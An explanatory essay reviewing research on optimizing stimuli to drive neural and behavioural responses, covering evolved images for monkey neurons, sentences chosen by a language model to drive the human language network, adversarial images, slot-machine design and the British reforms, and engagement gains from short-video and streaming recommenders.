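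A search that keeps the highest readings will also keep some that were high by chance, so it helps that the team retested one neuron two days later. They used 2,550 natural images and the top synthetic image from each round, showing each image 10 to 12 times. Images from later rounds still drew larger responses than those from early rounds. Ponce and colleagues also report that evolved images could draw larger responses than images optimized on network models of the neurons, which suggests that the models limited the gains in searches like Bashivan's.

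When the researchers moved, resized or rotated the images, the ranking of images by how strongly the neurons responded was less stable for evolved images than for natural ones. An image that drives one of these neurons very strongly may therefore do so only under specific viewing conditions.

### Sentences that make the brain work harder

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so they mostly use functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of activity in patches of brain that contain many neurons. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, applied the loop to language-responsive areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner, and the team fitted a model to predict their responses from the internal values of GPT2-XL, an early language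 model. They then used the model to rank about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts by predicted response, and selected the 250 highest and the 250 lowest.

In three new readers, the top sentences drew a response 85.7 percent above the average for the 1,000 ordinary ones, and the bottom sentences a response 97.5 percent below it. When the team showed four other readers the sentences in blocks of a single type, the top sentences' gain was only 12.9 percent. The three types ranked the same in both designs, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how the experimenters measure it. Both gains are relative to the average ordinary sentence, which the top 250 of 1.8 million should beat if the model has any accuracy at all. Beating the best ordinary sentence would be a much harder test.

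The team also rewrote random sentences step by step to raise the brain activity the model predicted. In two readers, the rewritten sentences evoked 57 percent more activity than ordinary sentences, a smaller increase than sentences selected from existing texts had produced. The gap between the two increases could be chance with so few readers, but it may also be because the rewritten sentences often resembled lists of words, which were absent from the model's training data.

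The sentences that drove the most brain activity are odd, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will," while "We were sitting on the couch" was among the least stimulating. To find out what made the difference, Tuckute and colleagues had 3,600 people rate the sentences on ten properties. Activity followed an inverted U for both grammaticality and plausibility. Slightly broken sentences drew more activity than either word salad or smooth, sensible prose. They suggest that a sentence has to resemble language closely enough to engage the network, and that beyond this point activity rises with processing difficulty.

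Activity in these areas is therefore a poor measure of a sentence's appeal. Once the researchers had accounted for how improbable a sentence's wording was, knowing how exciting people found it did not improve the prediction of brain activity. Sentences that were more positive or easier to picture drew slightly less activity. A speech written to maximize this response would be hard to read.

### The amygdala

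The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, seems a more worrying target because it is involved in emotion. Earlier work such as *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* had generated images to excite computer models of it. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) went further by showing such images to people in a scanner.

The researchers averaged predictions from models of eight people's brains. They picked the 65 photographs with the highest predicted amygdala response from a set of 72,000, and another 65 with a predicted response near zero. They then altered the near-zero photographs to raise the predicted response, stopping once it had made 95 percent of its total gain. Most of the altered images showed human faces with strong expressions, including smiles, open mouths and visible teeth.

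Six new people viewed all the images. The optimized images drew a clearly stronger amygdala response than the neutral photographs they came from. The response was no stronger than the response to the best of 72,000 natural photographs, and the difference between the optimized images and those photographs was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.870).

This result might reflect a limit of the amygdala, but it could also come from the method. The model averaged across other people's brains, and stopping the search early kept the images varied but slightly lowered the predicted response. Chen and colleagues expect the limit to rise as the underlying image models improve, and think that models trained on more data from a single person might do better. They also ran searches for several visual regions, where the predicted response levelled off within 300 steps. For most participants and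 regions, the optimized images beat the best natural ones, but only in the predictions of a second computer model.

*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) used human subjects to test images optimized for specific visual regions of the brain. In four of five regions, images optimized for that region drew a stronger response than images optimized for the others. The difference was significant in three regions for one person and in one region for another. This shows that a model can be used to target a chosen region, which is easier than drawing a stronger response than any natural image does.

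### Changing what people see

A brain scan can't show whether the person noticed anything. In a separate line of research, scientists change images and ask people what they see. This work began with adversarial images, which are pictures altered very slightly to mislead a neural network. The network may label an elephant as a clock, while people still see an elephant. Researchers long assumed that human vision was immune to changes this small.

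Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, suspected that the changes did not work on people because they relied on quirks of the network. They switched to networks that had been trained on adversarial images, so that the tiniest changes no longer caused errors. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Two typical photographs are about 130 apart on this scale, and they concentrated on changes of up to 30.

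The 119 participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animals. At size 30, about 90 percent of their answers no longer matched the animal in the original photograph. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60 percent of the time, while guessing would give 11 percent. Blending in a photograph of the target animal had no effect at changes up to the same size, and neither did alterations from an ordinary network. Alterations typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as the network's.

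These effects are far larger than a 40 percent rise in firing. But an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the original label, and the alterations often add recognizable features of another animal to the picture. Someone who sees a photo of a dog with a cat's features added and answers "cat" may be describing the altered image accurately.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used much fainter alterations, which changed no pixel by more than 2 to 16 brightness levels out of 256. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants looked at two nearly identical versions of a photograph for as long as they liked and picked the one that was, for example, more like a cat. They chose the version the network favoured roughly four to six percentage points more often than chance, and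 the bias grew with the size of the alteration. In one of the experiments, people's choices matched the smallest alteration on 52 percent of trials, compared with 85.3 percent for a neural network that had played no part in designing it. Participants made few errors when naming what was in a single image, even with the largest alteration.

Forced choices can mislead, because people have to pick something. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) re-examined adversarial images on which people had seemed to agree with networks. Participants were partly making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers. Veerabadran and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking two questions about the same pair of images, such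 as which is more like a cat and which is more like a truck. The answers changed with the question, so people can't just have been picking the more distorted picture.

### From activity to choice

A neuron needs about a millisecond to recover after each spike, which caps its firing rate at roughly 1,000 spikes per second, and most neurons fire far more slowly. This cap doesn't carry over to behaviour in any simple way, because a choice depends on which of several signals is stronger. Suppose a viewer picks whichever of two options has the larger signal at that moment, and the signals are noisy. If the average gap between them is d, measured in standard deviations of the noise, the chance of picking the first option is

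$$P = \Phi(d),$$

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below d.

With no gap, the viewer picks each option half the time. An alteration that adds 0.05 to d raises the first option's share to 52 percent, which is the effect of the faintest alterations in experiments like the cat-and-truck one. An alteration that adds 1 raises it to 84 percent. If the viewer would otherwise pick that option only 5 percent of the time, the same two alterations raise its share to 5.5 and 26 percent. So a modest change in brain activity can sway an evenly balanced choice but have little effect on a nearly settled one. This fits the finding that people showed a bias when choosing between two almost identical photographs but still named the animal correctly.

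The monkey experiments measured firing rates, the language and amygdala experiments measured blood oxygen, and the adversarial experiments recorded people's immediate answers. None of them tested whether people later wanted to see more of the optimized material or came to believe anything because of it. *MindPilot* (2026), which optimizes images in a loop with human participants, comes closest. Most of its targets are features of brain waves measured at the scalp, but one is how positive people say an image makes them feel. A good rating given right after seeing a picture is closer to a measure of liking than a spike count is, but it doesn't show whether the person would choose to keep looking.

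Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could make faint alterations on a very large scale, so that a weak effect on each viewer adds up across a population. They leave open whether such alterations could make a politician look more trustworthy, rather than more like a cat.

In the image-evolution experiments, the monkeys viewed pictures that got steadily better at exciting one of their own neurons. Each session still lasted only one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey was willing to keep looking at the screen.

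## Slot machines

Slot-machine makers have spent decades trying to increase how long people keep playing. In *Addiction by Design*, the anthropologist Natasha Schüll describes an industry that shapes the game's algorithm, the cabinet, the casino building and the supply of cash to maximize "time on device". Operators track players to learn what works. The addicted gamblers in Schüll's account play to stay in "the zone", where they can lose themselves, and no longer to win. They keep playing even when they are exhausted and out of money.

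Forrest and McHale (2024) point out in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* that gambling companies have seldom shared their data. Outsiders therefore can't plot playing time against design effort, and researchers have instead used simulated machines and population surveys. More recently, British regulators have forced designers to remove some features, which shows what happens when some of the optimization is undone.

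### How the machines work

A modern slot machine contains a random number generator that runs through about 4.3 billion values, at roughly 1,000 per second. The value it has reached when the player bets determines the result (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019, *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*). The reels only display that result, so designers can change what a loss looks like without changing what it costs the player.

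A slot machine pays out after an unpredictable number of plays, a pattern psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule. Someone who puts a coin in a vending machine and gets nothing stops at once, but a slot machine player needs a long run of losses to tell bad luck from a machine that has stopped paying. If a game pays on one spin in five, the next ten spins will all lose 11 percent of the time, and the next 20 about 1 percent of the time.

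Designers also control how often a loss looks close to a win. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* describes virtual reels, which make the symbols next to a jackpot symbol come up disproportionately often. Suppose each of three reels has 20 positions, one of them a jackpot. If all positions were equally likely, three jackpots would line up once in 8,000 spins, and each reel would stop one place away from its jackpot 10 percent of the time. The program can instead draw one of 100 numbers for each reel, with one number assigned to the jackpot and ten to each position beside it. Three jackpots then line up once in a million spins, but each reel stops one place away from its jackpot 20 percent of the time.

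Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* of Schüll's book describes two simpler methods. A taller viewing window reveals the symbols above and below the winning line, so players see more near misses. "Teaser strips" are animations that fill the spinning reels with winning symbols, which the game replaces with the real ones when the reels stop.

Video machines also let people bet on many lines at once. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of a player who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost five cents, but the machine plays sounds and animations much like those for a win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

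Disguised losses let a designer increase the number of apparent wins at no cost to the owner. A game that returns 90 percent of the money staked could pay nine times the stake on one spin in ten. Or it could pay three times the stake on one spin in five, and three quarters of the stake on two spins in five. The owner keeps a tenth of the stakes either way, but the second game presents 60 percent of spins as wins and the first only 10 percent. This tuning has a limit, because a game can't present more than 100 percent of spins as wins.

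Speed determines how quickly all this costs money. If a player bets s per spin, the operator keeps a fraction h of stakes and the game runs at v spins per hour, the average loss per hour is s × h × v. A budget of B therefore lasts, on average,

$$T = \frac{B}{s\,h\,v}.$$

British online slots must now take at least 2.5 seconds per spin, which allows at most 1,440 spins per hour. In Forrest and McHale's data, operators kept 4.2 percent of stakes on online gaming, a category that includes slots, casino games and bingo. If slots keep the same share, a player betting £1 a spin at the maximum speed loses £50 in about 50 minutes on average.

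A player would lose the same £50 in half the time on a game twice as fast, and in twice the time on one that kept half as much of each stake. The operator can therefore change how quickly the player loses money in a single session, but can't take more than the player can spend. To earn more, the operator needs the player to find more money or come back another day.

### Laboratory tests of single features

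The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed in 1953 that near misses keep people playing, and noted that this encouragement "costs the owner of the device nothing." The best-known test is Kassinove and Schare's 2001 experiment. Participants played a simulated four-reel machine for money, and each group saw near misses on 15, 30 or 45 percent of spins. After 50 spins, the wins and near misses stopped, and the researchers counted how many more times people played.

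The 30 percent group played most, averaging 10.3 further spins, compared with 5.9 in the 15 percent group and 6.7 in the 45 percent group. This looks like an inverted U. Kassinove and Schare argued that rare near misses don't become linked with winning, while very frequent ones lose the link because so often no win follows. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, a more recent study, still presents 30 percent as the near-miss rate that drives persistence.

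The evidence for that peak is weak. The best and worst groups differed by 4.4 spins, or about 11 seconds of play at the current British speed limit. Pisklak and colleagues also point out that the average describes these data badly, because most people stop early and a few play for a long time. The standard deviation in the middle group was 11.5 spins, so if the data followed a bell curve, nearly a fifth of the players would have made fewer than zero spins.

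Other experimenters have found the peak at a different rate or found no peak. MacLin and colleagues offered recreational gamblers three machines with the same three rates. Players persisted longest at 45 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ghezzi and colleagues ran three experiments, and near-miss frequency had an overall effect in only one, where the peak was at 66 percent. Cote and colleagues did find that near misses prolonged play, but every win in the first phase of their experiment came right after a near miss. With 12 near misses and nine wins, a near miss meant a 75 percent chance of winning on the next spin, so players had a good reason to continue that they would not have on a real machine.

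Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests. Eight pigeons learned to peck for food on a game that paid out one time in five. When the wins stopped, the researchers replaced them with either near misses (the first two circles red) or "far misses" (the last two). The birds pecked an average of 613 times with near misses and 784 times with far misses. In a version with slightly different displays, the averages were 678 with near misses and 573 with far misses. Neither difference was statistically significant.

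They repeated the test with 296 students, 178 of whom played beyond the 300th spin, when the wins stopped. Again, near misses had no significant effect on how long they continued. But the students' game was far more generous than a casino's. A spin cost five cents and had a one-in-five chance of paying 40, so players got back an average of eight cents per spin before the wins stopped. The sudden change from those returns to no wins at all may be easier to notice than an ordinary losing streak.

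The last experiment casts doubt on the test. Eight more pigeons learned that a signal reliably meant food, and they clearly responded to it. Yet seeing the signal after the food stopped did not make them work longer. If even a reliable sign of food doesn't prolong play in this kind of test, the failure of near misses to do so is only weak evidence that they don't work. Near misses may still work in casinos, but researchers have not reliably shown that they do, let alone found the most effective rate of near misses.

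Near misses can change people's skin conductance, heart rate and brain activity, but as with the optimized images, such a reaction doesn't show that anyone will keep playing. In one experiment, rats tried to collect winnings more often after a near miss than after a complete loss, as if they had partly mistaken it for a win. But when the wins stopped, they gave up no later than rats that had never seen near misses. An analysis of 36 people at real casino roulette terminals also found no sign that near misses made them play longer or bet more often.

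The evidence is stronger for disguised losses, at least as a way of misleading players. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* explains that people tend to bet on as many lines as they can, which gives them more disguised losses than real wins. It cites an experiment in which novices' skin conductance rose as much after disguised losses as after wins, and more than after ordinary losses.

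In *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) changed the sound that followed a disguised loss. Players tend to pause after a win before they spin again. When a negative sound replaced the celebratory one, their pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses. At least some players also gave lower estimates of how often they had won. So sound helps make the loss feel like a win, but we can't tell from this how much more time or money people spend because of it.

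### More machines and more years

In 2007, LaPlante and Shaffer proposed that populations adapt to gambling. Zoglauer, Czernecka and colleagues (2022) list the proposed mechanisms: the novelty wears off, people learn from one another, the bad consequences become more common, and prevention and treatment improve. If adaptation is strong enough, problem gambling should level off or fall even as the number of machines grows.

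In *Access or adaptation?*, Storer, Abbott and Stubbs (2009) studied problem gambling using 34 surveys from Australia and New Zealand, leaving out two with anomalous results. Each additional machine was associated with about 0.8 more problem gamblers (95 percent range 0.6 to 1.0). With machine density held constant, the share of adults with a gambling problem fell by about 0.09 percentage points a year.

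One more machine per 1,000 adults goes with a rise in problem gambling of about 0.08 points, which a year of adaptation would roughly cancel. Problem gambling therefore rises if machines spread faster than that and falls if they spread more slowly. This calculation works only within the range of the data. Beyond 2007, the same model predicts a negative number of problem gamblers in a place with no machines.

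Storer and colleagues also fitted a curve that could bend. It peaked at one machine for every ten people, far more than any of the surveyed places had, and the bend was not statistically significant (p = 0.245). They report no evidence of a plateau, but these surveys could easily miss a gentle one. If a survey of 2,000 people finds that 1.5 percent are problem gamblers, its margin of error is plus or minus half a percentage point, a third of the estimate.

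The decline over time may have happened because, as Storer and colleagues suggest, some people stop being problem gamblers when they run out of money, go to prison or kill themselves. A population could then seem to be growing resistant when it has only lost its most vulnerable players. People may also move on. In a seven-year study that the paper cites, most regular gamblers either cut back sharply or switched to other gambling, mainly lotteries.

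The decline is also some evidence against the idea that each generation of machines is much more addictive than the last, because such machines would have pushed the trend upwards. It's weak because the surveys counted machines without recording their features, and public warnings or better treatment could have hidden the effect of more addictive designs.

Companies have good reason to put more machines where people already gamble heavily, so some of the 0.8 may reflect demand that existed before the machines arrived. Vasiliadis, Jackson and colleagues (2013) describe growing evidence that availability is associated with more spending, longer play and more problem gambling, but an association can't show which came first.

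### A few players lose most of the money

An average response reveals very little about slot machines because losses are so unequal. In the Australian state of Victoria, people with a gambling problem make up 0.9 percent of adults but accounted for 67 percent of machine losses in 2022–23, according to the State Government of Victoria's *Losses by gambling product and risk status* (2025). Including everyone at some risk of harm raises the share of losses to 95 percent. In Massachusetts, researchers found that problem and at-risk gamblers supplied 90 percent of revenue from legal gambling, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024).

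These shares partly result from how problem gamblers are defined. The questionnaire used to identify them includes a question about whether they have bet more than they could afford to lose, so people who lose heavily are more likely to qualify. Account records avoid this circularity. Forrest and McHale analysed a year of transactions (2018–19) from about 139,000 British online accounts and ranked the customers by how much they staked.

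| Online slots customers, by total stakes | Share of the operators' winnings |
|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Top 5 percent | 69.9 percent |
| Top 20 percent | 90.4 percent |

The average account in the top 1 percent lost about 340 times as much as the average account in the bottom 80 percent. Some concentration is normal in business. Forrest and McHale cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top fifth of customers accounted for 67 percent of sales. Slot machine losses are much more concentrated than that, and the heavy tail is in the customers rather than in the content.

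This gives an operator a strong incentive to tune a game for its heaviest players. If the top 5 percent of players lose a tenth more, the operator gains as much as if the bottom 80 percent lose nearly three quarters more. A feature that most people find dull or irritating can still be very profitable. So a feature could show no average effect on ordinary students in a laboratory and still have a large effect on the few people who supply most of the revenue.

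The Victorian figures also show that access alone can't explain why machine players lose more than lottery players. About 40 percent of adults bought lottery tickets or scratchcards and only 11 percent played gaming machines, yet the average machine player lost about 16 times as much as the average lottery player. Without problem gamblers in either group, the ratio is still between five and six. The machines' fast, continuous play is a likely cause, though people who want to gamble heavily may also choose machines because they allow it.

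British survey data also link slots to problem gambling. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, reports that the association remains after adjusting for people's wider gambling and other factors. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because slots players gamble more overall, but the adjustment can't remove all the differences between people who choose slots and those who don't.

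### What happened when Britain weakened the machines

In October 2021, Britain changed the design of online slots but left them as easy to access as before. The new rules, summarized in the Gambling Commission's *Assessment of Online Games Design changes* (2023), limited spin speed and banned autoplay, which had let a game run without the player pressing anything. They also banned winning sounds and images for returns no larger than the stake, and required games to display the player's net result and time spent. The Commission compared data from a sample of operators for the six months before and after the change.

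| Online slots | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Stakes above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Accounts losing over £50 a month | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Accounts losing over £200 a month | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Accounts losing over £1,000 a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Total spins | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |

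Individual sessions became less intense, with average spins per session (total spins divided by sessions) falling from roughly 182 before the change to 155 after. But people played more sessions, and total spins rose slightly. The number of sessions longer than an hour also rose by about 6 percent, although their share of all sessions fell. Losses fell most in percentage terms among accounts losing over £1,000 a month, the group a weaker game should affect most if design drives heavy losses.

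The comparison has no control group, and it sets April to September against the following autumn and winter. Slots were already becoming more popular, so total play might have grown faster without the rules. The figures do show that removing several features at once didn't cause play to collapse. That could mean that slightly more or less tuning around the current design has little effect, or that the remaining features were enough to sustain play.

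Britain then capped bets at £5 per spin from 9 April 2025, and at £2 for people aged 18 to 24 from 21 May. Operators' yield from slots (stakes minus winnings paid out) was £773 million in January to March 2026, up 12 percent from the same months a year earlier, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026). The previous quarter's yield of £788 million was the third quarterly record in a row, according to the Commission's *Market impact data on gambling behaviour* (2026).

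The average session again appeared to shrink, from 136 spins to 124 and from £4.01 in yield to £3.82. But some operators had changed how they measured sessions during the year. Counting by account avoids that problem. Active accounts rose by 6 percent and spins by 7 percent, so the average account played about 1 percent more spins. The yield per spin also rose, by nearly 5 percent. The average account therefore lost about 6 percent more than a year earlier, before adjusting for inflation.

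So about half of the growth came from additional accounts and most of the rest from larger losses per spin, even though the maximum stake had fallen. The cap had so little visible effect partly because few bets had exceeded it. In 2021, only one stake in 30 was above £2. A player who bets £5 every 2.5 seconds can also still stake £7,200 an hour and, at a 4.2 percent margin, lose about £300 on average. The cap may have protected some of the heaviest players, but the published totals don't list their losses separately.

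Machines in betting shops are a rough comparison group, because the online cap doesn't apply to them. Their yield was almost unchanged over the same year, at £276 million. Demand for this kind of game was evidently growing much faster online, where a player can start a session anywhere. Some of the money may also have come from other gambling. Tupikova (2026) reports in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* that online casino yield grew by 14.8 percent in 2025–26 while online betting fell by 6.6 percent.

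A fuller evaluation of the reforms was still in progress in May 2026, with findings due later that year, according to *Gambling*, a minister's written parliamentary answer (Murray, 2026). A better comparison may come from physical machines. From June 2027, new Category B machines in Britain will have time and loss limits and an on-screen record of the player's net position. They will not have "turbo" play or "slam stops", which let a player cut a spin short. *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that existing machines are exempt. The same customers could therefore have access to both old and new designs in the same venues.

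## Short-video feeds and the recommenders behind them

A short-video app such as TikTok chooses each clip for one viewer and records how long they watch it, whereas a slot machine offers every player the same game. The app's recommender, the software that chooses the clips, can therefore learn from every swipe. Companies also publish more about recommenders than casinos do about slot machines. Netflix has released the results of large experiments, and the Chinese company Kuaishou, whose short-video service has about 400 million daily users, often reports how much viewing time a new version of its recommender adds.

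### How a feed picks the next clip

A feed has a fraction of a second to pick from millions of clips, so it narrows them down in stages. The first stage, candidate selection, finds clips that the viewer might like. *RecGPT* (2024) describes a version at Kuaishou in which a neural network summarizes the viewer as six lists of numbers, and the system looks for clips whose own lists match closely. This comparison is crude but fast enough to run on a huge library.

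A second model examines the remaining candidates more carefully. It predicts how long the viewer will watch each clip and how likely they are to like it, share it or comment on it. The Kuaishou model in *UniFormer* (2026) scores 512 clips per request. The feed then combines the predictions into a single score, typically a weighted sum such as

$$S = T + a\,P_{\text{like}} + b\,P_{\text{share}},$$

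where T is the predicted watch time in seconds, the P's are predicted probabilities, and the company chooses the weights a and b.

Suppose the model predicts 20 seconds of viewing for one clip, with a 2 percent chance of a like and a 0.2 percent chance of a share. For another, it predicts 12 seconds, with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 5 percent chance of a share. If a, the weight on likes, is 20 and b, the weight on shares, is 60, the first clip scores 20.5 and the second 17. If the company raises b to 200, the first scores 20.8 and the second 24, so the same predictions can produce quite different feeds.

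A last stage reorders the best clips, for example to avoid showing several similar ones in a row. The viewer's reactions become training data for the next version, and engineers keep adjusting the weights. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, list changes to the weights of plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings among Netflix's routine updates. They describe such signals as proxies for Netflix's real goal of keeping members subscribed.

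This loop has a weakness, because a recommender learns little about clips it doesn't show. When Kuaishou tested a system called OneRec-V2, engagement rose, but views of newly uploaded clips fell by 44.7 percent on its main app and 36.7 percent on Kuaishou Lite, according to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). If that continued, creators would have less reason to upload new work, and engagement might eventually fall. A one-week test can't detect such a delayed effect. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a later version that reserves part of the candidate list for new clips. In a test in Brazil, it still increased time per device by 0.37 percent.

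### What better ranking adds

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how much engagement Netflix would lose if it went back to simpler recommenders. They fitted a model of choice to 35 days of viewing by about two million American members. In this model, the chance that a member watches something on a given day is

$$P = \frac{A}{1+A},$$

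where A adds up the appeal of every title to that member, with a bonus for titles that Netflix recommends, and the 1 represents everything else the member could do. The team then calculated how P would change under three other recommenders.

| Recommender | Engagement (current system = 100) |
|---|---|
| Random titles | 84 |
| Most popular titles | 88 |
| Matrix factorization, Netflix's method about ten years earlier | 96 |
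| Current system | 100 |

Matrix factorization describes each viewer and each title with a short list of numbers learned from past viewing. It raises engagement from 88 to 96 percent of the level Netflix's present system achieves, and everything Netflix has added in the decade since supplies the last 4 points. The later gain is half as large, although it probably took much more money and computing power. Random recommendations keep 84 percent of engagement, partly because members can search for a title or continue a series.

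The team tested the model with an experiment in which Netflix showed some kinds of titles more often and others less, with eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of what people would switch to correlated at 0.86 with what they did. But the experiment changed the recommendations only about as much as routine tests do, so the estimates for replacing the whole recommender are extrapolations.

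Aridor and colleagues have more direct evidence on recent updates. In a 60-day experiment with 8.5 million users in early 2025, Netflix froze the recommender for some users while the rest received every update. The updates increased hours viewed by 0.37 percent and days with any viewing by 0.21 percent. The second figure is about 5 percent of the estimated loss from going back to the recommender of ten years earlier. Since 60 days is less than 2 percent of ten years, the recommender was improving about three times as fast as its average over the decade. This comparison is rough because it combines an experimental result with a model's estimate, and short-run gains may not all last. Still, it's some evidence that Netflix has not run out of improvements.

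The additional viewing seems to have been of slightly lower quality. People started 0.62 percent more titles, but hours viewed rose by less. The share of plays that reached 30 minutes and the share that received a thumbs-up both fell a little. Aridor and colleagues suggest that some of the additional plays were of titles people would not have bothered with under the older recommender.

The formula for P also shows why the heaviest users respond least. If A is 1, a member watches on 50 percent of days, and a 10 percent increase in A raises that share to 52.4 percent, a relative gain of almost 5 percent. If A is 9, the member watches on 90 percent of days, and the same increase raises the share to 90.8 percent, a relative gain of less than 1 percent.

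Ranking probably matters more in a feed than on Netflix, because the feed decides what comes next. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election campaign in which some consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a feed with the newest posts first. The time they spent fell by about a fifth on Facebook and a tenth on Instagram. These users still saw posts from friends and from pages they had chosen to follow. An unranked TikTok would show random clips from strangers, so its viewing time would probably fall much more.

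The experiment also found that after three months, the chronological feed had changed what people saw but had not detectably changed their political attitudes or how polarized they were. So ranking can strongly affect attention without measurably affecting belief, at least over a few months.

### Larger models at Kuaishou

Most published improvements at Kuaishou are tiny. *Divide and Conquer* (2023) reports that a new method of candidate selection raised time in the app by 0.096 percent in a July 2022 test with over 40 million users. A year later, the method in *RecGPT* raised watch time by 0.017 percent. *KuaiFormer* (2024) reports gains in watch time of 0.13 to 0.41 percent and ranks this among Kuaishou's most significant experiments of the year on candidate selection. For someone who uses an app for two hours a day, a 0.1 percent gain adds about seven seconds a day.

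In 2025, Kuaishou made a larger change. It tested replacing the separate stages with OneRec, a single model that generates a list of recommended clips much as a language model generates words. *OneRec* (2025) reports that a version with 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) raised watch time by 0.57 percent over the existing system, and one with a billion raised it by 1.21 percent. Additional training on viewers' preferences brought the gain to 1.68 percent.

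Making the model ten times larger therefore added 0.64 points. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount, going to ten billion parameters would add another 0.64, but two sizes are too few to test that assumption. Under the same assumption, the preference training added about as much as making the model five times larger.

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reports a later test in which OneRec alone only matched the old system. Nearly all the gain came from a reward model, which scores possible recommendations so that the app can show the best. This is best-of-n with a proxy. *PROMISE* (2026) extends it by scoring recommendations while the model is still generating them, and *UniFormer* enlarges the ranking model instead. The table gives each one's percentage gain over the system it was tested against.

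| Test | App time, main app | App time, Lite | Watch time, main app | Watch time, Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OneRec Technical Report* | 0.54 | 1.24 | 1.98 | 3.28 |
| *PROMISE* | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| *UniFormer* | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 1.11 |

In percentage terms, watch time rose roughly three to seven times as much as app time. If watching takes up most of the time people spend in the app, much of the extra watching must have replaced other things they do there, such as browsing or reading comments. A company that reported only watch time would overstate how much more attention it was getting.

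The smaller gains in 2026 don't prove that returns are diminishing, because OneRec replaced a whole system while the later tests changed parts of one. Companies also tend to publish their successes. Small gains can still add up. If Kuaishou made fifty lasting improvements a year, each adding 0.1 percent to time in the app, that time would grow by about 5 percent a year and double after almost 700 improvements.

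### Why better predictions add so little time

Recommenders are still becoming more accurate as they are scaled up. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that the quality of Meta's recommenders followed a power law as the computing power used in training increased a thousandfold, with no sign of a plateau. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Meta said in 2025 that design changes to GEM, a model that selects ads, had doubled the benefit of adding a given amount of data and computing power.

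More accurate predictions can only help a feed choose better from the clips it has. Suppose the appeal of 512 candidate clips follows a bell curve. The best of them is on average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean. If predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with true appeal, the clip the feed picks averages about 2.4 above. Perfect predictions would close that gap of 0.6, but any further gain would require a larger or better supply of clips. Even a much more appealing clip might not add much viewing time if the viewer has to get up for work.

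Meta has also used viewers' reactions to improve the content itself. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company's researchers trained a reward model on the performance of past ads, then used it to further train a language model to write ads that the reward model scores highly. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those with the new model got 6.7 percent more clicks per view than those with a model that had only learned to imitate good ads. The p-value was 0.03, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent.

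This is a much larger percentage than Kuaishou's gains in app time, but ad clicks start from a very low level. If one view in 100 leads to a click, a 6.7 percent increase means about seven more clicks per 10,000 views. A click also takes only a moment, while more viewing has to take time from something else.

### Total time, and where it comes from

Average time on social media fell between 2022 and the end of 2024, even though improving recommenders might be expected to increase it. For *Have we passed peak social media?* (2025), the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch analyzed surveys by the research company GWI in more than 50 countries. He found that use had dropped almost 10 percent from its 2022 peak, to two hours and 20 minutes a day. The decline was steepest among teenagers and people in their twenties, although use in North America kept rising.

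People estimate their own screen time badly, and some of the fall may reflect life returning to normal after the pandemic. Even at its peak, average use was far less than the number of hours people are awake.

Company figures look more like growth in time spent. Meta (2025) told investors that better recommendations had led to 5 percent more time on Facebook and 10 percent more on Threads in the third quarter, and that time spent on Instagram video had risen more than 30 percent in a year. But the number of people using at least one of Meta's apps each day had also grown by 8 percent, so if the Facebook figure is a total for all users, each person may have spent no more time there than before.

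The growth in Instagram video is also a poor measure of growth in Instagram as a whole. If video made up half the time on Instagram and grew by 30 percent while total time grew by 5 percent, time spent on everything else in the app would have fallen by 20 percent. In July 2026, Meta reported that its largest update yet to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, had raised Instagram sessions by 0.15 percent, according to TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram*. That is about the same as a typical published gain at Kuaishou.

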